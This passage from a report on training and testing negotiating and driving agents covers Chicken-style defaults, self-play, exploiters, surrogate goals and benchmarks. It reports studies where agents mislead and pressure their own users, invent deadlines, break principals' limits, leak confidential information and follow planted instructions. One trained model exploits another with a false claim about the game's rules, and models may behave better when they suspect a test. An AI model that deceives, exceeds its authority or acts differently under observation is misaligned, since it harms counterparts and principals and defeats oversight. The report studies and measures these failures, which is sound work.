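Most agents will need several of these. The printer buyer already has its $500 limit in outside code and its target price in the prompt, which leaves its general bargaining style to training. The outside code has to cover every way the agent can act. A price check in the purchasing system won't stop the agent from accepting $505 by email if it can also do that. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if the software around it is badly configured or a tool gives it too much freedom.

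Prompts are the easiest to change, but they may work in a simple game and fail in a more complicated one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) prompted an untrained model to reciprocate. The model played roughly tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in two bargaining games.

### What developers write about other agents

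*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to generate examples and to rank the model's responses.

When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous to it, but it need not follow their instructions. It can treat them "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial". The default is to start politely and then respond to evidence, somewhat like tit-for-tat. It covers manner and trust but not price, such as whether the agent should pay $430 or $470.

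In the constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions may also learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the person. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of examples of conceding on price might become more compliant in other situations. But they favour clear rules when mistakes would be very serious, when judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". The last of these is a good reason to make a policy on threats a clear rule.

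OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks the sources of a model's instructions. The October 2025 version tells models to obey users and developers except in certain categories of request, and calls its overarching goals "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict (OpenAI, 2025). A selling agent on the other side of a deal is neither a user nor a developer, so its demands don't have that authority, but the model could still give in to them.

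Both companies say their models can fall short of these documents. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps revising both the document and the models. A designer can use such documents to learn what a developer intends, but has to measure what the model does.

### How training partners shape the result

Suppose an agent learns Chicken, with C at 10, by meeting thousands of partners once each. It can't tell them apart, and its reward is its own payoff. If 8% of the partners hold firm, the agent averages 0.12 by holding firm and −0.08 by yielding, so it learns to hold firm. If 12% hold firm, the averages are −0.32 and −0.12, so it learns to yield. The best default changes at 10%, the break-even probability. In a pool of 25 partners, going from two firm partners to three can reverse what the agent learns.

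The agent doesn't learn how close the decision was. If the agent that learned to hold firm later works where 30% of counterparts hold firm, it loses 2.3 per meeting, while yielding would lose 0.3.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose a clash means a loss of 10,000 and one partner in 5,000 holds firm, which is twice the break-even probability. In 1,000 training meetings, the agent has an 82% chance of never meeting a firm partner, so it will probably learn that holding firm always works. The designer can make firm partners 100 times as common in training, but must then divide the loss from a clash by 100 to keep the agent from becoming far too cautious.

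The same partners can teach opposite lessons in different games.

| Firm partners in training | Learned in Chicken, C = 10 | Learned in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold firm | Trust |
| 15% | Yield | Trust |
| 30% | Yield | Do not trust |

An agent trained with cooperative partners becomes exploitable in games of trust, because it never has to learn how to respond to betrayal. In Chicken, the same training makes it pushy. An agent trained with hostile partners learns to trust no one in the Stag Hunt and to give way in Chicken.

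The choice of reward matters as much as the choice of partners. In the Chicken table, the two payoffs add up to −20 if both sides hold firm and to zero otherwise. If an agent is rewarded for the sum of both payoffs, it never gains by holding firm, and it learns to yield to everyone as long as some partners hold firm.

Piche and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two language-model agents divide ten coins. In each round, each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Each agent averages 50 a round when both are honest and the coins always go to whoever values them more, compared with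 27.5 when both always ask for all ten.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when rewarded for their own scores. They told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. Agents rewarded for the joint score averaged 49.9 with each other but got only 17.5 against greedy agents, which got 50.6. Neither reward taught agents both to cooperate with cooperative partners and to resist exploitation by others.

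### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains with copies or past versions of itself. It starts by acting at random, plays many games, makes the actions that scored well more likely, and repeats. Its partners improve as it does, so nobody has to write a skilled opponent.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used this method to train a driving agent at Apple. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users in each simulated world, and one neural network controlled them all. Each road user had its own mix of rewards for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. An agent could see the others' positions and speeds but not their goals or driving styles, so it had to learn to cope with counterparts whose intentions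 it couldn't check.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. The resulting agent beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on those benchmarks or on any human driving. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that the agent had caused only five that it could have avoided.

It also averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that this figure came from a self-play evaluation, so the other drivers were following the same policy. That project adapted the method, aiming to drive in the city of Tartu, and its agents didn't reach Gigaflow's performance. The benchmark scores are also weak evidence for self-play in particular. *CaRL* (2025) scored 93.1 on one of the three benchmarks, against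 Gigaflow's 93.8, using a thousandth of the data, and describes self-play as a complementary technique.

Copies may learn a convention that works only among themselves. If they learn that the driver coming from the north goes first, they never crash into each other. But a stranger who follows the opposite rule goes when the agent goes and yields when it yields. If each comes from the north half the time, half of their meetings end in a crash and the agent averages −5.

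Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured a milder version of this problem. Their agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. After pure self-play, they collided in 1.0% of tests with copies of themselves. They collided in 2.7% of tests among recorded human road users, and were at fault in 2.1% of those tests. They also sometimes drove aggressively through narrow gaps.

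The researchers then added human driving data in two stages. They first trained a separate model on 30 minutes of recordings to predict what human drivers did, and froze it. They then ran self-play again, adding a penalty that grew as the agent's choices moved away from that model's predictions. The agent could still depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward outweighed the penalty.

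| Training | At-fault collisions among recorded road users |
|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitating 52 days of human driving | 1.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, agents tended to wait for others to pass instead of squeezing through. But they left the road more often than after self-play alone (1.4% against 0.6%). The recorded road users kept to their original paths whatever the car did, so these results can't show whether real people would learn to push in front of a car that waits.

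Language models that train by talking to themselves have a related problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between copies of a model drift into the same patterns whatever the topic. A negotiator trained only on such conversations could be badly prepared for a counterpart that argues differently.

### Varied and adversarial partners

An agent with only one training partner may learn little more than how to deal with that partner. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained against a single standard opponent beat that opponent by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to an agent trained by self-play by an average score of 14.3 to 0.7.

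Population training uses a varied pool of partners. One air-hockey team's method, described in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024), had four steps:

1. Train three agents with different styles of play, using self-play and a standard opponent.
2. Save frozen copies of them as they improve.
3. Put those copies into a pool and train a new agent from scratch against it, drawing an opponent at random for each game.
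4. Add new frozen opponents every 1,000 games, up to a total of 25.

Keeping old versions matters because an agent that only plays against its latest version can forget how to handle earlier ones. Piche and colleagues used a similar pool in a game about dividing hats, books and balls. Without the pool, their agents' average score fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents get.

Air hockey is a zero-sum game. In Chicken or the Stag Hunt, which are not zero-sum, the mix of partners in the training pool determines which default the agent learns, so a varied pool isn't enough. The designer has to match the pool to the counterparts the agent will meet, including those who will change their behaviour once they learn how the agent behaves.

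Letting the agent watch its partner before committing also helps. Suppose 30% of drivers hold firm, and one in ten of these slows down on the approach, compared with nine in ten of those who will yield. The agent should put the chance that a driver will hold firm at 4.5% if the driver slows down and 79% if the driver keeps the same speed. With C at 10, the agent can learn to hold firm when the other driver slows down and yield otherwise, whereas without seeing the approach it can only learn to yield to everyone.

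A designer can also train partners specifically to exploit the agent. The designer freezes the agent, trains a second one that is rewarded only for what it gains against the first, and then adds the second to the training pool. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that ordinary self-play searches for the most robust strategy. It may therefore miss some of these attacks, because it doesn't search for every way to beat a given opponent.

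Piche and colleagues showed that training can easily produce an exploiter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to maximise its own score in Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to raise its score by exploiting the larger one. It sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had a similar result.

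Adding exploiters to the pool should teach an agent to resist such tricks, but in a game like the Stag Hunt, too many of them will make it distrust everyone.

### Accounting for the partner's learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner is also learning, the agent's actions affect what the partner will do later. Opponent shaping takes this effect into account. LOLA, an early method, included a model of the partner's learning, and agents trained with it learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the computation it requires grows with the square of the network's size, which makes it impractical for language models.

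Advantage alignment is a cheaper method, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average action in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage alignment replaces that number with

A + βγBS

Here A is the action's advantage for the agent and B is its advantage for the partner. S is the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier in the game, with more weight on recent ones. The designer sets β, which controls the strength of the new term, and γ, which controls how much the future counts.

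Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action lowers the agent's score by 1 and raises the partner's by 1. If the game has gone well for the agent and S is 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so training makes this generous action more likely. If the game has gone badly and S is −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, so training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to reward partners that treat it well and to stop being generous to those that don't. It needs the partner's scores only during training.

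In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 a round with each other, compared with 1 without the new term. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy agents, they scored 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, and lost far less than the agents rewarded for the joint score did.

Advantage-aligned agents aren't the best choice in every market. They averaged 44.9 with fully cooperative partners, while fully cooperative agents averaged 49.9 among themselves. If every counterpart were either fully cooperative or greedy and never adapted, a fully cooperative agent would do better than an advantage-aligned one as long as fewer than about 36% of counterparts were greedy. Advantage alignment has a clearer benefit when counterparts learn. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximise its own score against a frozen advantage-aligned agent,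 the new agent learned to cooperate.

The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, so a designer would have to test each trained agent separately. The successful runs all used one family of small models. When the researchers tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs failed and the model began to produce malformed text. Agents can also use opponent shaping to exploit others. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, a method with which language-model agents steered their opponents into exploitable positions.

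### Surrogate goals

A designer can also train an agent so that threats against it do less harm. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

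The agent's surrogate goal is to prevent the burning. Suppose the supplier demands $20, threatens $100 of harm, and always carries out its threat, and the agent refuses 30% of such demands. The principal loses an average of 0.7 × $20 + 0.3 × $100 = $44 per threat. If the supplier threatens to burn money instead, the average loss is 0.7 × $20 = $14. The supplier collects as much as before, so it has no reason to object.

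For this to work, the agent must give in to the harmless threat exactly as often as it would to the harmful one. If it gave in less often, the supplier would do better to threaten real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways to get a language model to do this:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
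- A three-step method asked the model whether it faced a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for its response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method runs each step in a fresh context. When the model decides whether to give in, its context contains only an ordinary threat, with nothing to indicate that the original was harmless. In a single conversation, the information that nobody would get hurt might lead the model to refuse more often.

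The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. Each scenario had a harmful threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in. They first had to adjust the basic instructions, because some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

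They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a bush fire. A model with a surrogate goal should behave as usual in these scenarios. If it starts campaigning against artists who burn banknotes, it is applying the goal too broadly.

| Method | Match between responses to harmless and harmful threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
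|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. But it failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

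A serious limitation is that the researchers did all their fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which was already an older model and is now far behind. Current models follow complicated instructions much better, so a simple prompt might now be enough. The scenarios also let the agent only give in or refuse. With more options, an agent could reply to hostile adverts with its own adverts, but it would have no obvious equivalent response to burning money.

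The experiment also didn't include an agent that made threats, so it couldn't show whether such an agent would switch to harmless threats. If Bob's agent responds the same way to both kinds of threat, Alice has no reason to switch. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but then he would suffer real harm more often when a counterpart ignored the surrogate goal.

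Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burning. If she suspects a trick, she will threaten the adverts instead. Bob could publish the three prompts and let her check that his agent is running them, but only if they share a way to verify software. Alice, in turn, needs to give Bob's agent some proof that she is burning the money. Otherwise she could pretend to burn $100 while moving it to another of her own accounts, and her threats would cost her nothing.

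## Testing the default before and after release

Training can give an agent a default its designer didn't intend, and a good average score may hide this. An agent that always yields will look fine in a test where every partner is polite. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which take advantage of those opponents' quirks but remain easy for others to exploit. A designer therefore needs to test the agent against several kinds of counterpart and record a separate result for each.

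### A panel of six counterparts

| Counterpart | What it does | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Fair partner | Goes when it has priority, yields when it doesn't, and splits a price evenly | Needless concessions and needless fights |
| Trained exploiter | Does whatever pays best against this particular agent | A default that others can learn and use |
| Partner that never yields | Holds firm whatever the agent does | Crashes, endless haggling and escalation |
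| Partner that errs at random | Acts fairly but makes the wrong move 10% of the time | Feuds that start with an accident |
| Copy of the agent | Runs the same model with the same settings | Deadlocks and conventions that work only among copies |
| Real authority | Gives valid orders that override the usual rule | Ignoring a police officer or a principal's new limit |

An agent could pass the last test by obeying everyone, so the tester should pair each valid order with a similar one from somebody who has no right to give it. On a freeway, the valid order might come from a patrol car slowing traffic. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a driverless Waymo that tried to pass such a car. For a buying agent, the valid order might be a lower price limit from its principal, and the false one might be a seller's claim that the law caps the discount.

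The tester trains the exploiter against a frozen copy of the agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this test on Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because Solly's policy was fixed, a small network was enough for the exploiter. The researchers trained a separate exploiter for each seat, in case some seats made Solly easier to beat. Against more advanced versions of Solly, the exploiter's winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round. A designer can use the same measurement to check whether each new version of an agent is harder to exploit than the last.

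### What to measure

Four scores cover most of the failures in the table:

- Loss to the trained exploiter is what the agent loses per meeting once the exploiter has stopped improving.
- Clash rate and clash cost need separate figures, because a hundred scratches and one death can have the same average cost on some scales.
- Needless concessions are what the agent gives a fair partner that would have settled for less. If a fair printer seller would take $450 and the agent pays $465, the needless concession is $15.
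- Stalled encounters are meetings that reach the time limit although a solution existed, as when two cars each wait for the other to go.

The usual measure of exploitability can be misleading outside zero-sum games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In Chicken with C at 10, this average is 1 for two agents that always yield and 9 for two that always hold firm, because either firm agent would gain 9 by yielding. But a counterpart that knows an agent always holds firm can profit from that knowledge only by yielding. The tester should therefore report the agent's own payoff against the exploiter.

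### Three defaults compared

Suppose a priority rule favours each side in half of all meetings. A staged agent yields when it doesn't have priority. When it has priority, it keeps going, but gives way at the last safe moment if the counterpart is still coming. In 5% of those late attempts, it fails to stop in time and the two crash.

The table gives the average payoff per meeting for this agent and for two agents with fixed defaults. The partner that errs makes the wrong move 10% of the time.

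| Counterpart | Always yield | Always hold firm | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair partner | −0.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Trained exploiter | −1 | 1 | −1.23 |
| Never yields | −1 | −10 | −1.23 |
| Errs at random | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.07 |
| Copy of the agent | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The staged rule does best with fair and error-prone partners, but the exploiter beats it even more easily than it beats the agent that always yields. The exploiter never gives way because it has learned that the staged agent will eventually back down. The result of zero crashes for two copies of the agent that always yields is misleading, because neither copy goes and every meeting stalls.

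Each default comes out ahead with some mix of counterparts.

| Mix of counterparts | Always yield | Always hold firm | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% fair, 5% exploiters, 5% never yield | −0.55 | −4.50 | **−0.12** |
| 20% fair, 80% never yield | **−0.90** | −8.90 | −0.98 |
| 95% exploiters, 5% never yield | −1.00 | **0.45** | −1.23 |

Holding firm scores best in the last row because nearly all the counterparts have learned to keep clear. It still crashes in 5% of meetings, so it would do far worse if a crash meant a loss of 10,000 instead of 10. With losses that large for both sides, the staged rule beats always yielding in the first mix only if fewer than about one in 500 of its late attempts to stop fail. Designers should therefore publish the results for each counterpart, so that others can recalculate the scores for a different mix or different stakes.

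### How many trials rare clashes need

If the true clash rate is p, the chance of seeing no clash in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the 3/n version.

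After 300 trials without a clash, the clash rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. One clash raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) suggests saving effort by adding trials only while the agent still has a realistic chance of passing.

The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials involve children, the upper limit for children is still 1%. Repeating the same scenarios doesn't help much. If a tester runs 100 scenarios 300 times each, and the agent behaves the same way each time it meets the same scenario, the tester has only 100 independent trials and the upper limit is 3%.

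Retesting can defeat a rule that passes any agent that completes 30,000 trials without a clash. An agent with a true clash rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If a designer tests ten slightly different versions, all with that same clash rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

Testers can run fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous encounters. Suppose clashes happen only when the counterpart holds firm, and 1% of counterparts do. To keep clashes below 1 in 10,000 meetings overall, the agent has to clash in fewer than 1% of meetings with firm counterparts. Testers can show this with 300 clash-free trials against firm counterparts, instead of 30,000 against the usual mix. But if 5% of counterparts actually hold firm, the same 300 trials show only that the overall clash rate is below 5 in 10,000.

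A tester can compare two defaults by running both through the same encounters and counting those in which only one clashed. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that control networks, uses this method because it is more direct than comparing overall rates.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Three benchmarks from 2026 each test part of the panel. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 1,535 scenarios built from a catalogue of AI risks. In each scenario, the model advises one of two sides, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Both sides choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and in the main results the same model advises both.

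Both sides cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, 57% of the Stag Hunts and 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The Chicken figure may include cases where only one side yielded, since the scoring often treats that as equal to mutual cooperation for the two sides combined. The models differed widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

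A high score in Chicken does not necessarily mean that an agent has a good default. An agent that yields to everyone would get full marks, but it would also be the easiest to exploit. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by six points on average, which mainly hurt the most cooperative models.

They also tested ways to improve the outcomes with six of the models. A trusted mediator that advised both sides raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But in Chicken, messages raised mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised them to 38%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight. A designer who adds a messaging channel to prevent clashes should therefore test it especially in Chicken.

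*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, which tests bargaining over a price. The counterpart is a program with a hidden reservation price, and a language model puts its offers into words without affecting them. The program comes in six types. Four differ in whether the program responds mainly to its own situation or to the agent's last moves, and in whether its messages reveal its attitude. A fifth adds random noise to its prices, and the sixth bargains hard and applies pressure. Thirteen models each negotiated 1,800 times, and in a third of these negotiations no price suited both sides.

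All but the weakest model closed more than 90% of the possible deals, so the deal rate was a poor measure of how well they bargained. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% but took only 52% of the available gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 69%. A simple program that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer also closed 99.9% and took 39%.

Every model gained less when the counterpart's messages revealed its attitude than when they did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. Most models did worst against the hard bargainer, while random noise did little harm.

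*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) adds a simulated principal that sets a limit, keeps some decisions for itself and sometimes tightens the limit partway through. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 252 everyday disputes and sales, each under seven counterpart tactics, for 1,764 scenarios. The agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

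Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in 6% to 75% of the test scenarios. Of their agreements, 48% broke at least one of those rules. Liu also ran simple programs for comparison. One that accepted the first offer never succeeded, and one that never conceded succeeded 13% of the time, mostly when walking away was correct. A program that shared evidence, challenged supposedly final offers and asked for approval when necessary succeeded 92% of the time, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked.

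Instructions planted in the counterpart's messages lowered success by 12 percentage points, while false claims of authority, such as an invented legal cap, had no measurable effect. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of the agreements the models reached met the old limit but not the new one.

| Counterpart | GT-HarmBench | TERMS-Bench | SovereignNegotiation-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair partner | No | Yes | Yes |
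| Trained exploiter | No | No | No, but a script exploits any limit the agent reveals |
| Never yields | No | Partly, when no deal is possible | Partly, when the counterpart stonewalls |
| Errs at random | No | Yes | No |
| Copy of the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Real authority | No | No | Yes, the principal |

None of the three benchmarks includes a counterpart that trains against the agent, which is the most serious gap for anyone choosing a default. A designer can start from these benchmarks but has to build that counterpart separately. Liu also left out the leading closed models, and ran the models that can reason at length with that ability switched off or set low.

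### Why a good result may not carry over

An agent may bargain differently when its user is around. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations by eight models in seven games. In some negotiations, the agent had only written instructions. In others, it could also consult a simulated user, who had to approve the deal.

With a user present, agents won 13.7% more on average and conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They also presented a user's flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, up from 3%. Misconduct towards the counterpart, such as inaccurate claims and made-up deadlines, rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs. Agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs. None of this misconduct was associated with better results.

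When the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra winnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6% of runs. Pan and colleagues conclude that the user's presence alone causes much of the misconduct. A lack of information could also explain it, because agents without a user had the user's preferences in their instructions, while agents with a passive user had to ask and seem to have learned too little. Either way, a tester should run the panel both with and without a user.

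A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that running more tests adds little in that case, because they all measure the policy the model adopts when it thinks it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of such suspicion, and it found signs in only 0.34% of samples. This low rate is reassuring about their benchmark, but a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. A tester can check further by replaying real encounters from the agent's logs and comparing the agent's behavior in the replay with its original behavior.

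The wording of a test also affects how agents choose. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, models made socially good choices 10.6 percentage points less often on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. A tester who shows an agent only a payoff table may therefore conclude that it is much more selfish than it will be in a real negotiation.

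The counterpart's tone can also have a large effect on an agent's results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buying agents against sellers that begged, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 against the begging seller and 0.13 against the insulting one. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.70 and 0.50 against the same two sellers. Each member of the panel should therefore make the same offers in several different tones.

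Small samples add to the uncertainty. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, found that comparisons between models became stable only after about 150 runs of each pairing. For an agent that yields half the time, the margin of error is 31 percentage points either way after ten runs and eight after 150. They also found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 held firm in 96% of Chicken games, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A designer who switches to another size of the same model therefore has to test the default again.

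Finally, the exploiter may be too weak. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a study of a board game about alliances, notes that a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on what an agent can lose. Training against the study's strongest program would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained the exploiter against an imitation of it. In the experiment by Piche and colleagues, the exploiter did badly for about its first 50 training steps, so a tester who stopped after 40 would have called the larger model safe.

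Strong play against ordinary opponents is also weak evidence that an agent will resist exploitation. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an exploiter that learned to take advantage of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games extremely well. A tester should train several exploiters from different starting points, continue training well after their scores level off, and report the default's worst result.

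### Monitoring after release

Suppose a car passes 30,000 trials without a clash. If a fleet of 1,000 cars each has 20 similar encounters a day, that makes 20,000 encounters, and the test result is consistent with two clashes every day. But two days of driving by the fleet also provide more evidence than the test did. A company can use evidence from driving to decide when to expand, starting with ten cars, which take 150 days to reach 30,000 encounters, and adding more only while no clashes occur.

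For each encounter, the agent should log:

- the time and place, the software version and the default in force
- its estimate of the chance that the counterpart would hold firm
- what the counterpart did, and at what distance or price
- who yielded, how long it took and what it cost each side
- whether the counterpart could tell it was dealing with an AI agent
- any near miss, human intervention or order from an authority

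Near misses matter because they are more common than clashes and so reveal a trend sooner.

The clearest sign that people have learned the default is that more of them refuse to give way where the agent has worked for a long time, but not where it has just arrived. If pedestrians are also stepping in front of human drivers more often than before, the cause is probably something else. Other signs are pedestrians stepping out when vehicles are closer, and suppliers becoming less flexible with each order. If a buying agent needs approval above $470 and more and more sellers settle at exactly $470, they may have learned its limit.

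The company also has to allow for chance. If 5% of counterparts normally hold firm, 1,000 encounters a week should include about 50 firm ones. By chance alone, the number would reach 70 about once in 300 weeks. A holiday or a street festival could explain one such week, but the company should look for a cause if there are several in a row.

The company should decide before release what will make it change the default. A serious clash, or a failure to obey a real authority, should move the agent to its safest fallback until someone finds the cause. Slow exploitation needs a different trigger, because the break-even calculation won't reveal it. To detect it, the company should compare losses under the current default with the losses it would expect under another.

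For example, suppose a company's agents buy 1,000 printers a month, each worth $500 to the company, and sellers have learned to hold out until the average price rises from $450 to $465. The increase costs the company $15,000 a month. If walking away more often would bring the price back to $450 but lose 10% of the deals, the lost deals would cost $5,000 a month, so the company should have its agents walk away more often. Results will probably get worse at first, because sellers who still expect the old concessions will hold out for them.

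It is best to try a new default in some districts and keep the old one in others. If a company changed half the cars on every street, pedestrians couldn't tell which were which and would respond to the average of the two defaults. After every change, the agent should also go through the whole panel again with a newly trained exploiter, because the old exploiter learned to beat a default the agent no longer uses. Passing again doesn't guarantee that the new default will work after release. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had to stop its freeway rides for the second time in 2026, even after an earlier software fix.
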